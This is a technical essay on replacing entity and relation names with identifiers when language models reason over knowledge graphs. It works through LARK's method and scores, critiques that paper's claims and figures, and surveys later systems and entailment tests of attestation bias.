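# Replacing names with identifiers when language models reason over knowledge graphs

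## Knowledge graphs, logical queries and what a name tells a language model

A knowledge graph is a set of facts written as triples, each linking two entities by a relation. In the triple (Chile, capital, Santiago), Chile and Santiago are the entities and "capital" is the relation. Public graphs such as Wikidata, Freebase and DBpedia hold facts about subjects such as people, places and films, and many companies keep private graphs. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) dates the modern use of the term to 2012, when Google announced its own knowledge graph. Database programs search these graphs directly. More recently, researchers have begun copying parts of a graph into a large language model's prompt and asking the model for answers that follow from them.

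A weakness of this practice is that the model's training text included a great deal about Chile and Santiago, so its answer to a question about them may come from memory and not from the triples in the prompt. One remedy is blinding, in which the experimenter replaces names with identifiers (meaningless codes such as e5 or r2), lets the model reason over the codes, and then puts the names back into its answer. LARK, the system Choudhary and Reddy (2023) present in *Complex Logical Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, replaces the name of every entity and relation. Other researchers use partial blinding, which leaves some names visible. It mostly takes experiments to find out whether blinding makes models keep to the supplied facts and what useful information disappears with the names, but part of the answer follows from what a logical query is.

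### Triples and queries

*Neural Graph Reasoning* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a knowledge graph G as a set of entities E, a set of relations R, and a set of triples (h, r, t) in which h and t come from E and r comes from R. Triples have a direction, so (Chile, capital, Santiago) and (Santiago, capital, Chile) are different triples, and only the first is true.

A logical query is a question built from relations with "and", "or", "not" and "there exists". Its answer is a set of entities, possibly empty. Ren and Leskovec (2020), in *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, use the example of the presidents of European countries that have never held the World Cup. To answer it, one starts at Europe and follows the relation "located" to get the European countries. One then starts at the World Cup and follows "held" to get the countries that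 have hosted it, takes everything outside that set, and keeps what the result has in common with the European countries. Following "president" from each remaining country gives the answer. Four operations are enough for queries of this sort:

- **Projection** starts from a set of entities A and a relation r, and collects every t for which the graph contains a triple (h, r, t) with h in A.
- **Intersection** keeps the entities that two or more sets share, and corresponds to "and".
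- **Union** pools the entities of two or more sets, and corresponds to "or".
- **Negation** takes the complement of a set, meaning every entity in E outside it.

"There exists" needs no operation of its own here. The query asks for presidents of some country with the right properties, and the country is an intermediate result between two projections. Ren and Leskovec also do without a union operation, since an entity belongs to A or B exactly when it is not both outside A and outside B.

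Negation needs more care than the other three. The complement of the World Cup hosts contains every entity that is not a host, including presidents and rivers, so it depends on which entities are counted as present. The complement also depends on how one reads a missing triple. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a graph with no triple linking Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. A closed-world reading takes this to mean that he did not star in the film, while an open-world reading leaves it unknown whether he did. The set operations above use the closed-world reading.

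### Two senses of hallucination

A language model that answers a question over a supplied graph has two sources of information, the prompt and its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in its weights. Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases*, contrast a graph, which holds facts explicitly in symbols that a person can read, with a model's weights, which hold them implicitly.

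When the supplied facts conflict with the real world, "hallucination" can mean either an answer that is false in the world or one that the supplied facts do not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines the term relative to a chosen reference world and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. In summarisation the reference is usually the source document, even where that document is wrong, while in open-ended question answering it is usually the real world.

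An answer can be true without being supported by the supplied graph. In *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Lo, Tsai and colleagues (2023) gave models the incomplete triple (Tim Burton, education, ?) with no other context, and the models filled in the California Institute of the Arts. Burton did study there, but DBpedia contains no such triple, so the answer would have been unsupported if DBpedia had been the supplied graph.

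Choudhary and Reddy use "hallucination" for answers that the graph does not support, which is the sense that matters for blinding. Even a true answer is a hallucination in this sense if it does not follow from the supplied facts. Blinding does not protect against errors in the graph itself, and a model that reasons faithfully from false facts will reach false conclusions.

### A small example

Suppose a graph holds the three triples in the left-hand column below. The first is false, because Australia's capital is Canberra.

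| A graph with a false triple | A graph with true triples | Either graph after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| (Australia, has_capital, Sydney) | (Portugal, has_capital, Lisbon) | (e1, r1, e2) |
| (Tasman Sea, has_port, Sydney) | (Atlantic Ocean, has_port, Lisbon) | (e3, r2, e2) |
| (Tasman Sea, has_port, New Plymouth) | (Atlantic Ocean, has_port, Casablanca) | (e3, r2, e4) |

The question is which capital of Australia is a port on the Tasman Sea. Projection from Australia along has_capital gives {Sydney}. Projection from the Tasman Sea along has_port gives {Sydney, New Plymouth}. The intersection, {Sydney}, is the correct answer over this graph.

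Suppose a model recalls Canberra from memory. It uses {Canberra} where the first projection should give {Sydney}, and the intersection with {Sydney, New Plymouth} is empty. That result is correct about the real world, because Canberra lies inland, but it is wrong for the supplied graph, even though the model's memory is accurate.

After renaming, the prompt contains only the right-hand column and the question of which entity is both an r1 of e1 and an r2 of e3. The projections give {e2} and {e2, e4}, their intersection is {e2}, and a lookup table outside the prompt turns e2 back into Sydney. The model's weights may still hold associations with the word "Australia", but the prompt no longer contains the word that would trigger them. The string "e1" stands for thousands of unrelated things in the training text, and nothing connects it with a country.

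The three triples in the middle column are true, but renaming turns them into the same text as the other graph. A language model's output depends on its prompt, and on chance where the model samples its words, so it must treat the renamed Australian and Portuguese graphs alike. When the names are visible, what the model learned in training supports one graph and contradicts the other.

### What the renaming must satisfy

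The mapping from names to identifiers must be one-to-one, so no two names may share an identifier. Suppose the graph had the true triple (Australia, has_capital, Canberra) alongside (Tasman Sea, has_port, Sydney), so that the correct answer was the empty set. If Canberra and Sydney both became e2, the intersection would wrongly contain e2.

Each name must also get the same code everywhere it occurs in the graph and the query. If Sydney became e2 in the first triple of the example and e5 in the second, the two projections would no longer connect and the answer would be lost. The answer would also be lost if the experimenter replaced the names in the graph but left "Australia" in the query.

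Finally, someone must be able to reverse the mapping. A one-to-one mapping has an inverse, so in practice this means keeping the lookup table and not showing it to the model.

Consistency applies to names, and one entity can have several. Hogan and colleagues point out that many graphs do not assume that different names stand for different entities; in their Chilean example, "Región V" and "Región de Valparaíso" are the same region. A mapping that meets all three requirements would still give that region two unrelated codes. A reader who knows Chile might notice the duplicate in the original graph, but nobody could notice it in the renamed one unless a triple links the two codes as the same.

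### Why correct answers survive

Let p be a renaming that meets these requirements. Write p(G) for the graph with every name replaced, p(q) for the query with every name replaced, and Ans(q, G) for the set of correct answers to q over G. Then

Ans(p(q), p(G)) = p(Ans(q, G)).

In words, if we rename the entities in the graph and the question in the same way, the new answers are the original answers with the same renaming applied. Database theorists have long treated this property as part of the definition of a query. *First-Order Queries* (Rudolph, 2021) states the same equation and considers only queries that satisfy it. The textbook chapters *Expressiveness and Complexity* give the intuition behind it, which is that the constants in a database have no properties except the relationships that the database records among them.

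The proof is by induction over the operations. The inductive step shows that if the equation holds for the parts of a query, it holds for the whole.

The simplest query is a single named entity a. Its answer is {a}, and after renaming it is {p(a)}, as required.

For projection, let A be the answer to the part of the query already evaluated, so the corresponding answer in the renamed graph is p(A). An entity x is in the renamed projection when p(G) contains a triple (p(h), p(r), x) for some h in A. Every triple in p(G) comes from a triple in G, and because p is one-to-one, this one must come from (h, r, t), where p(t) = x. So x is the code of an entity t in the original projection. The same argument works in reverse.

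For intersection, p(A ∩ B) = p(A) ∩ p(B). This again requires p to be one-to-one, and the Canberra and Sydney mix-up above shows how the equality fails otherwise. For union, p(A ∪ B) = p(A) ∪ p(B) under any mapping. For negation, p maps the complement of A in E to the complement of p(A) in p(E), provided that the entity set is renamed too. This completes the induction for queries built from the four operations.

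Some queries, such as those in which several "there exists" variables form a loop, do not break down into a sequence of sets. For these, the argument uses assignments of entities to variables. An assignment satisfies a condition in G exactly when the renamed assignment satisfies the renamed condition in p(G). If an entity makes a "there exists" true in G, its code makes the renamed statement true in p(G).

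This result also holds for partial blinding, because a mapping that leaves some names unchanged is still one-to-one as long as no code matches a remaining name. There is therefore no logical reason to hide one set of names rather than another, since the correct answers are preserved whichever names are hidden.

The other is that the equation concerns correct answers, not the model's answers. Some programs satisfy a version of it by construction. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Double Equivariance for Inductive Link Prediction*, study neural networks whose internal representations of a graph change in step with any reshuffling of its entities and relations. Such a network must treat (Red Bull Racing, racing driver, Sergio Pérez) and (Google, employee, Jeff Dean) alike when the two sit in the same position in graphs of the same shape. *THOR* (2026) extends this requirement to graphs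 whose triples have extra qualifiers. A language model has no such property built in. It reads the triples as text, in some order, with numerals in the codes, and any of these can affect its answer. *Expressiveness and Complexity* gives "the first vertex in the stored order" as an example of something that is not a query, because it depends on how the data are laid out. A language model could well answer that way. So a blinded model can still go wrong, though not by recalling an answer such as Canberra.

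### Where the guarantee does not help

The equation compares two exact answers to a query already in logical form, each computed from triples that are present. This is not enough in three common situations.

**The graph lacks the needed fact.** If the example had no triple for the capital of Australia, the correct answer over the graph would be empty, with or without renaming. With names visible, the model could supply Canberra from memory. Real graphs have many such gaps. Freebase lacks a birthplace for 93.8% of the people in it and a nationality for 78.5%, according to counts that Ren and colleagues cite. They call an answer "easy" if the visible graph yields it and "hard" if only the complete, unseen graph would. Their example asks at which universities the Turing Award winners in deep learning work. The visible graph leads only to Toronto, through Geoffrey Hinton, while Montreal and New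 York University depend on missing links for Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. A model blinded to names can reach hard answers only by guessing from patterns in the visible triples. Because the visible graph doesn't support hard answers, a benchmark that gives credit for them rewards going beyond the graph, which blinding is meant to suppress.

**A question in ordinary language has to be matched to the graph.** The left-hand side of the equation contains p(q), which assumes that somebody has already turned the question into a query. If a person asks "Which capital of Australia is a Tasman port?", something must connect "Australia" with e1, a step called entity linking, and "port" with r2. Relations often have to be matched across different wordings. Lo and colleagues, for example, accept "bornIn" and "birthLocation" as equivalents of DBpedia's "birthPlace". Any competent model can match those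 three names, but it would have to be told what r7 is before it could match "born in" to it. If a separate program does the matching before the renaming, the guarantee covers only the steps after the matching, and any errors the program made remain. If the model itself has to do the matching, it needs some of the names.

**Some deductions need a rule that comes from the meaning of a relation.** Hogan and colleagues observe that people deduce more from a graph than its edges contain. If a festival has a venue and the venue is in Santiago, then the festival is in Santiago, though no triple records this. They write that a machine needs to be given such rules formally. A language model has already learned many of these rules from ordinary text, but it can apply them only where it can see the words. Xu and colleagues give the rule that if m is the mother of c and m is married to f, then f is the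 father of c. Like other rules of this kind, it has exceptions. A model that sees mother_of and married_to can apply the rule without being told it. A model that sees r1(m, c) and r2(m, f) has no basis for concluding r3(f, c). Renaming has removed a premise here, because the rule was never in the graph and so had no renamed version. Writing the rule into the prompt and renaming it along with everything else fixes this, and the equation then holds again for deductions that use the rule.

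### What entity names and relation names carry

Two of these three problems weigh differently on the two kinds of name, and this is the best reason for considering partial blinding.

An entity's name lets a language model recall facts about that particular entity. Blinding is meant to remove these facts, since Canberra came from them. But the name also reveals the entity's type. Anyone who reads "Sydney" knows that it is a city, and so could be a capital or a port. Types help to rule out nonsensical triples. Lo and colleagues give the example (Reading, Berkshire; location; Jamie Foxx), which is invalid in DBpedia because "location" must point to a place and Foxx is a person. They call such errors "ontology hallucination" and class them separately from triples that are merely untrue.

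The name of a relation implies rules for how it can be used. Hogan and colleagues list many kinds of rule. "Nearby" is symmetric, so if the airport is near Santiago, Santiago is near the airport. "Part of" is transitive. "Venue" and "hosts" are inverses, so each can be inferred from the other. Location followed by "part of" gives location again, so something in a city is also in the region that contains the city. No two countries have the same capital. These rules hold whichever airport or country is involved, so a model can use them without recalling any facts about the entities.

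Relation names also carry some information about types, since whatever follows has_capital is presumably a city, even if the prompt calls it e2. A model can therefore still infer many types when only entity names are hidden. Hiding relation names as well removes those clues along with the rules. Where types matter and the relations do not reveal them, the experimenter can add a type label, such as "city 2" for Sydney, which restores the type without leading the model to recall facts about Australia. Relation names have no equally easy substitute, because someone would have to work out which rules the task needs and write each of them into the prompt.

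## LARK: answering logical queries with every name replaced

LARK hides the names of both entities and relations, and it supplies no type labels or rules to compensate. It can do without them because the queries it receives are already in logical form. Nobody has to match a question's wording to the graph, and the four operations don't require knowing what a relation means. Choudhary and Reddy say that hiding the names protects against hallucination. Their one experiment on this doesn't show it, mainly because they never counted unsupported answers.

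### How LARK answers a query

The first of the paper's two versions runs LARK on Flan-T5, a language model from Google, and the second runs it on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The procedure is easiest to follow on the query about Australia. The query asks for a capital of Australia that is a port on the Tasman Sea, and the graph wrongly gives Sydney as the capital.

LARK first assigns a unique code to every entity and relation in the graph and the query. Australia becomes e1, Sydney e2, the Tasman Sea e3 and New Plymouth e4, while has_capital becomes r1 and has_port becomes r2.

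The program then retrieves a neighbourhood, meaning the triples around the entities in the query, because the whole graph would not fit into a prompt. It searches depth-first, following one path as far as allowed before trying the next. The type of query sets the depth, up to three steps. The search stops early if the text reaches the model's limit, which for Llama 2 is 4,096 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). The Australia query needs only one step. The program follows r1 from e1 and finds (e1, r1, e2), then follows r2 from e3 and finds (e3, r2, e2) and (e3, r2, e4).

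The formula printed in the paper does not quite describe this search. It includes a triple only if both ends are among the entities collected so far, which at the start are only e1 and e3. No triple links Australia to the Tasman Sea, so the formula would return nothing. Presumably the program requires only one end to match. The formula also includes only relations that occur in the query, which matters when judging what the model could have worked out from its prompt.

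Next, fixed rules split the query into single operations. A chain of three projections becomes three separate projections. The Australia query becomes two projections and an intersection, and the model gets a prompt for each, along with the retrieved triples:

1. Which entities are connected to e1 by r1? The correct reply is {e2}.
2. Which entities are connected to e3 by r2? The correct reply is {e2, e4}.
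3. Which entities do the two sets share? The correct reply is {e2}.

The program caches the first two replies and inserts them into placeholders in the third prompt. The first two prompts are independent, so they can run in the same batch. The language model works out the intersection itself, although a line of ordinary code would do it without error. A mistake in an early reply carries through to the end.

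The published algorithm returns the code e2 without translating it into a name, since a benchmark can compare codes directly. Looking up e2 in the table gives the readable answer, Sydney.

With the names gone, the model depends heavily on the prompt's wording, and the negation prompts are badly worded. For the condition "has not held the World Cup", LARK's template would ask for entities connected to the World Cup by any relation other than "held". That set leaves out every country with no link to the tournament, though all of them satisfy the condition. It also includes any host country that has won the tournament, because "won" is another relation. When a query has two conditions and only one is negated, the printed templates for its split version use the "other than" wording for both. A model that followed these instructions exactly would often get the wrong answer.

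### Three reasons for hiding the names

Choudhary and Reddy give three reasons for replacing names with codes. Codes take up fewer tokens than names. They keep the model from drawing on outside knowledge and giving answers that the graph does not support. They also remove whatever is specific to one graph, so the same procedure works on others.

The argument about transfer is the weakest of these. LARK involves no training on any particular graph, so a version with visible names would move to a new graph just as easily. Names can even help with transfer, since two graphs that share no codes may still share meanings. *SEMMA* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn raw relation labels such as "greatGranddaughterOf" into clean names and short definitions, which help the system handle graphs it has never seen. This step depends on the labels having meaning, so it would not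 work for a relation called r7.

The token argument was sound for the models of 2023. The argument about outside knowledge holds in principle because renaming preserves correct answers, but how much it matters in practice depends on how often a model that sees the names uses knowledge from outside the graph.

### Scores on three graphs

Choudhary and Reddy tested LARK on three standard graphs. FB15k, taken from Freebase, has about 15,000 entities, 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples. FB15k-237 is a subset designed to be harder, with 237 relations and 310,116 triples. NELL995 comes from a program that extracts facts from web pages, and has 114,934 triples.

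They compared LARK with embedding methods. Such a method learns a position for every entity in a geometric space, turns the query into a point or region in the same space, and ranks the entities by how well they fit. The measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the rank at which a correct answer appears. In per cent, a method that always put the correct answer first would score 100, and one that always put it second would score 50. These are the scores of LARK with Flan-T5 beside the best embedding method in each case:

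| Query type | FB15k: best embedding | FB15k: LARK | FB15k-237: best embedding | FB15k-237: LARK | NELL995: best embedding | NELL995: LARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One projection | 79.4 | 72.8 | 49.0 | 73.6 | 53.0 | 87.8 |
| Three projections in a row | 33.0 | 36.2 | 23.7 | 26.8 | 27.9 | 33.5 |
| Intersection of two sets | 74.0 | 66.9 | 33.9 | 46.1 | 39.8 | 51.3 |
| Intersection of three sets | 78.2 | 60.4 | 44.0 | 43.1 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
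| Union of two sets | 48.4 | 52.4 | 41.0 | 62.8 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| Intersection, then projection | 70.0 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 22.9 | 31.8 | 22.2 |

LARK's largest leads are on single projections in FB15k-237 and NELL995. It trails on all three graphs when a projection follows an intersection. Choudhary and Reddy attribute some of its losses on FB15k to a known leak between that dataset's training and test facts, which favours methods that train on the graph.

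LARK's results on queries with negation are mixed. On intersections of three sets with one negated, it scores 5.7 on FB15k, against 14.7 for BetaE, the method from Ren and Leskovec's paper. Choudhary and Reddy attribute this, and the low scores on pni queries, which combine negation, projection and intersection, to long prompts. This explanation is inconsistent with their own counts for pni, where the median prompt is 129 tokens long and at least 95% of prompts on every graph fit within 4,096 tokens. The wording of the negation templates seems a more likely cause.

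The LARK paper puts the gain from splitting queries at 20 to 33% in the Llama 2 version and 9 to 26% in the Flan-T5 version. The Flan-T5 scores for FB15k show a smaller effect on most query types. The score for an intersection followed by a projection rises from 18.3 to 23.5, a gain of 28%, but the score for an intersection of two sets rises only from 65.9 to 66.9. The average gain is just under 10% across the eight query types without negation that can be split.

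Some of the reported scores cannot be right. In a table of FB15k-237 scores by model size, the row for the largest model (Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters in the paper's later version, Flan-T5 with 11 billion in the earlier one) repeats the FB15k scores for the nine query types without negation. Only the five negation scores are for FB15k-237. In the earlier version, the row gives 66.9 for intersections of two sets, while the main results give 46.1, so the error exaggerates the benefit of a larger model.

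In the appendix, the smaller Llama 2's first answer is correct for 59.9% of two-set intersections on FB15k, yet a correct answer appears among its first three only 18.2% of the time. This is impossible on the usual definition, because a correct first answer is also among the first three. I would not put much weight on differences of about a percentage point in these tables, and the comparison between named and blinded versions depends on differences of that size.

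### Were the answers already in the prompt?

Researchers usually score these benchmarks on the "hard" answers, which depend on a triple missing from the graph. *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors* (2023) reports results for hard and easy answers separately, and *Logical Message Passing Networks with One-hop Inference on Atomic Formulas* (2023) removes the easy answers from the ranking and computes MRR on the rest. Even then, many queries are easier than they look, because *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (2024) shows that many answers to multi-step queries require predicting only some of the links, with the others already in the training graph. The later conference version finds that predicting a single missing link is enough in most cases.

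LARK's task seems to have been even easier. Choudhary and Reddy describe the retrieved neighbourhoods as "containing the answers", and their scores on single projections support taking this literally.

If the graph lacked the triple (e1, r1, e2) and the query asked for the r1 of e1, the prompt would contain nothing about e1's other relations, because the search admits only relations named in the query. The code for e2 would appear only if e2 occurred in another r1 triple nearby, and a model given codes instead of names could not recall the answer from memory. The prompts are also very short. On all three graphs, the median prompt for a single projection is 61 tokens long and the shortest is 58, which leaves room for the instructions, the question and perhaps one triple, so a model could name a missing entity only by luck.

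But LARK scores 73.6 on these queries in FB15k-237. *Improving Complex Reasoning over Knowledge Graph with Logic-Aware Curriculum Tuning* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later reported 49.0 for QTO, a much stronger method than those Choudhary and Reddy tested. The most plausible explanation is that the triples LARK retrieved usually included the answer. If so, the scoring must also have given credit for answers that anyone could read off those triples.

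The public code doesn't settle the matter for the later version. As of October 2024, the repository, *Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2023), had not changed since 2 May 2023, more than two months before Llama 2 came out.

If the answers were in the prompts, the comparison with embedding methods is unfair, because those methods had to predict facts that LARK could look up. An ordinary database program given the same triples would then have answered every query correctly, except those cut short by the token limit. Yet with Llama 2, LARK's first answer is correct for only 21.3% of three-step projections on FB15k-237. About a quarter of those prompts exceed the token limit, which explains some of the failures. In many of the others, the model presumably gave entities that did not follow from the supplied facts. Replacing the names prevents recall of facts about known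 entities, but does not prevent this kind of error.

### The version that kept its names

To measure the effect of the codes, Choudhary and Reddy also tested a version of LARK that kept the names of entities and relations. This version scored 0.01% higher on simple projections and 0.7 to 1.4% lower on more complex queries. They conclude that hiding names helps against hallucination and can also improve performance.

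Choudhary and Reddy attribute the named version's loss to missing evidence, not to hallucination. Names take more tokens than codes, so more of the named prompts exceeded the token limit, and the program dropped triples to make them fit. The experiment therefore changed both the names and the amount of evidence.

Losing triples can do a great deal of damage. In a separate test they sampled queries with prompts of between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, too long for Flan-T5. On two-set intersections from FB15k, the largest Flan-T5 scored 0.1 on these, against 66.9 on the full set. If the named version did as badly whenever it ran over, pushing one or two queries in a hundred past the limit would be enough to produce the whole reported loss. (I'd treat the 0.1 with some caution, because the same test reports scores for a query type whose longest prompt, by the paper's own count, is 981 tokens.)

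If the program drops a triple from a set that a negated query excludes, the entity in that triple comes back as a wrong answer. The model would be reasoning correctly from the triples it was shown, and the missing triple would cause the error whether or not the model could see names.

Simple projections offer a cleaner comparison, since nearly all the one-step prompts fit. Replacing the names made almost no difference there. But the benchmark could hardly have revealed whether the model was using its memory, because most facts in these graphs are true and so usually match what the model learned in training. Cases like the false triple about Sydney, where the graph contradicts the model's memory, would distinguish a model that follows the graph from one that relies on recall, but these graphs contain few of them.

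MRR is also the wrong measure for this purpose. Suppose one model answers the Australia query with Sydney, and another answers with Sydney followed by Canberra. Both score 100 because they put the correct answer first, although the second adds an answer that the graph doesn't support. A model that gives no answer scores as badly as one that makes something up. A test of whether blinding helps would need to give both versions the same triples, include facts that contradict the model's memory, and count the answers that don't follow from the triples, as researchers studying entailment and dialogue have done.

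Such a count would need to include errors that blinding itself causes. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from question answering without a graph. Asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, a model gave the expected answer, the United Kingdom. When a placeholder replaced the word "Europe", the model answered with a placeholder of its own that stood for no country. The equivalent in LARK would be a code that occurs nowhere in the graph, which a program could easily catch. A wrong code that does occur in the graph would be harder to notice, because e4 looks as plausible as e2 to a person reading the output.

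### What later systems do with names

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present ROG, a close successor to LARK, in *A Large Language Model Based Method for Complex Logical Reasoning*. Much like LARK, ROG replaces names with codes, retrieves a neighbourhood, splits the query and caches the replies. It runs on ChatGLM, a family of Chinese language models. They repeat LARK's claim that the codes reduce hallucination but do not test it, reporting neither a version with names nor a count of unsupported answers.

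The two papers' scores also don't show whether ROG improves on LARK. ROG reaches 81.4 on single projections in FB15k, but its paper doesn't compare it with LARK, and the methods that appear in both papers have very different scores in each. For example, GQE, an early embedding method, gets 55.9 on two-step projections in FB15k according to Zhang and colleagues and 15.3 according to Choudhary and Reddy.

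*ROG*, a rewritten version by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports the same main results but makes the stronger claim that the codes force the model to reason from the evidence. It also describes sensible precautions, such as requiring the model to write "none" when a set is empty so that it doesn't have to invent an entity. Zhang and colleagues add that the list of coded triples makes it easy to check whether the evidence supports each entity the model returns. That check would supply the count missing from Choudhary and Reddy's experiment, but Zhang and colleagues report no results from it.

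Unlike LARK, Xia and colleagues' system, LACT, keeps the names so that the model can use what it knows about the world to fill gaps in the graph. They fine-tune a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on queries whose training answers spell out the intermediate steps, starting mostly with easy queries. On FB15k-237, LACT scores 30.3 on three-step projections, against 26.8 for LARK, and 33.1 on intersections of three sets with one negated, against 3.4 for LARK. LARK scores higher on unions of two sets, with 62.8 against 56.5. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of names, because LACT was trained on the task and LARK was not.

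LACT lost less than 5% when trained on one graph and tested on another, so visible names do not seem to prevent transfer. It was less accurate on queries for which the search had retrieved fewer of the needed triples, but it answered some correctly even when the search had retrieved none. Those answers presumably came from the model's weights, and a system built like LARK, which hides names, would lose them.

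Some newer work hides names only as a test. *HiddenPathQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions in ordinary language, includes a condition that replaces entity names with codes but leaves relation names and entity types readable. The prompt also tells the model not to guess what a code refers to. Hiding only entity names reveals more about what names contribute than hiding everything does, because a change in the score has fewer possible causes.

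### Do long prompts still favour codes?

Choudhary and Reddy's figures show why length was a real difficulty in 2023. These are their token counts for four query types on FB15k-237:

| Query type | Median prompt | Longest prompt | Share under 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One projection | 61 | 30,326 | 99.9% |
| Three projections in a row | 329 | 208,616 | 75.7% |
| Intersection of three sets | 2,294 | 85,326 | 48.3% |
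| Intersection of three sets, one negated | 8,344 | 88,561 | 25.9% |

With limits like these, shortening the triples let more of the evidence fit in the prompt. But in 2024 Google began to offer models that accept a million tokens, and the longest of these prompts would fit even if names made it three or four times as long. The token limit is therefore no longer a reason to use codes for neighbourhoods of this size. One could now rerun the comparison between named and blinded versions with every triple present in both.

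The whole FB15k graph would take up about six million tokens even in codes, assuming roughly ten tokens per triple. Codes also save money where a provider charges by the token, although shorter names would do the same.

A model may use evidence poorly even when it all fits in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that ROG's prompts worked reliably only when the evidence was compact and free of distracting relations, so they cap the number of triples and prefer those whose relations occur in the query. This is a reason to retrieve fewer triples, whether or not they carry names.

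Newer systems often avoid the problem by letting the model fetch facts as it needs them. *GraphWalk* (2026) compares the two approaches on queries with "and" and "not". Models get either the full graph in the prompt or only its schema and tools for exploring it. The graphs are small, with up to 100 entities in the main experiments, and were generated for the test, so models cannot have memorised them.

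Agents that explore a real graph often rely on readable names to find relevant information. *KGVoyager* (2026) answers questions in ordinary language by searching for suitable classes and properties, exploring how entities connect, and then writing and testing a database query. Removing the tool for exploring relations between entities lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of how many returned answers are correct and how many correct answers are returned) of the open model GPT-OSS from 46.9 to 38.3 on one graph. The score of the much stronger GPT-6 Sol fell only from 85.4 to 83.9. The experiment left the names unchanged, so it does not measure how much they help. But an agent that has to search for properties by word would be unable to find the right one if every property had a name like r7. Once the query is finished, the database returns only what the stored triples support, regardless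 of what the model remembers about the names.

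## Entailment and dialogue tests: does hiding names reduce unsupported answers?

Choudhary and Reddy claimed that hiding names restricts a model to the supplied facts, but they never counted the answers that went beyond those facts. Researchers have made such counts in studies of entailment, where the task is to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Judging whether the triples in a prompt support an answer is much the same task. A model's answer is unsupported if it is "yes" when the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

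### Attestation bias

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that language models are more likely to affirm a conclusion when their training text supports it, regardless of the premise. They call this attestation bias. They tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, all now several generations old.

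Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, consists of pairs of short sentences about the same two entities. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but not the other way round. The answer depends only on the verb phrases, so it should be the same for any exporter and any crop. The test set has 1,784 pairs, half of which are entailments. Each prompt contained four worked examples, and the model had to choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. Neutral and contradiction both counted as "no".

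Outsiders cannot search the training text of most large models, so McKenna and colleagues tested whether the model recognised each hypothesis by showing it the hypothesis alone and asking whether it was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one that takes the same kinds of entity. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails that he is a politician from Texas, became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not. After this change, the right answer to whether the premise entails the hypothesis is almost always "no".

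GPT-3.5 still said "yes" to 41.3% of the hypotheses it had recognised as attested, against 18.8% of the others. The ratio between the two rates was 2.2 for GPT-3.5, 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail their hypothesis by accident, so some of the "yes" answers were correct. But these cases would have to be heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses to explain a gap of 22.5 points. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely changed its two rates, which fell to 39.0% and 17.6%.

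### What happens when the entities change

If a model recalls these statements through the names in them, changing the names should weaken the bias. McKenna and colleagues tried three kinds of replacement. With typed placeholders, the example becomes "location X exports tons of food Y". With random rare names, drawn from the least common 5% in a decade of news text, it becomes "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies". With random frequent names, drawn from the most common 5%, it becomes "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith".

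Each replacement has the same type as the original because a verb's meaning can depend on its object, as in "run a company" and "run software". *MemoReason* (2026), a newer test that also replaces entities, uses finer types, since swapping a school for a media outlet, for example, can leave a fluent sentence in which the entity no longer makes sense. In graph terms, all three changes hide entity names and leave relation names visible.

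McKenna and colleagues report precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true entailments that get a "yes"). The rate of false affirmations follows from these, because the two kinds of pair are equally common. Suppose there are N of each. A model with recall R correctly affirms RN pairs. If its precision is P, it affirms RN/P pairs in all, so RN/P − RN of them are wrong. Dividing by N gives

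false-affirmation rate = R(1 − P)/P.

With the original names, GPT-3.5 has a precision (P) of 0.624 and a recall (R) of 0.923, which gives a false-affirmation rate of 0.556. Each cell in the table below shows the percentage of entailing pairs that the model correctly affirmed, then the percentage of non-entailing pairs that it falsely affirmed.

| Model | Original names | Typed placeholders | Random rare names | Random frequent names |
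|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68 / 34 | 67 / 30 | 64 / 36 | 54 / 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 / 56 | 76 / 41 | 67 / 35 | 55 / 25 |
| PaLM-540B | 76 / 28 | 51 / 13 | 59 / 26 | 52 / 22 |

Placeholders reduced false affirmations in all three models, by about 15 points in GPT-3.5 and PaLM. But correct affirmations also fell, by 17 points in GPT-3.5 and 25 in PaLM. Overall accuracy rose from 67 to 68% for LLaMA, stayed at about 68% for GPT-3.5 and fell from 74 to 69% for PaLM. So the models mostly answered "yes" less often, without getting better at telling when "yes" was correct. This would still have modestly helped someone who acted only on the "yes" answers, because the unsupported share of those answers fell from 38 to 35% for GPT-3.5 and from 27 to 20% for PaLM.

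Some of the lost correct answers had probably come from memorized facts rather than from the premise. A model that has memorized that India exports rice can affirm the hypothesis without using the premise, but not when India is replaced by "location X". The strangeness of sentences with placeholders does not seem to explain the losses, because GPT-3.5 and LLaMA lost even more correct answers with random names, which are real names in ordinary sentences.

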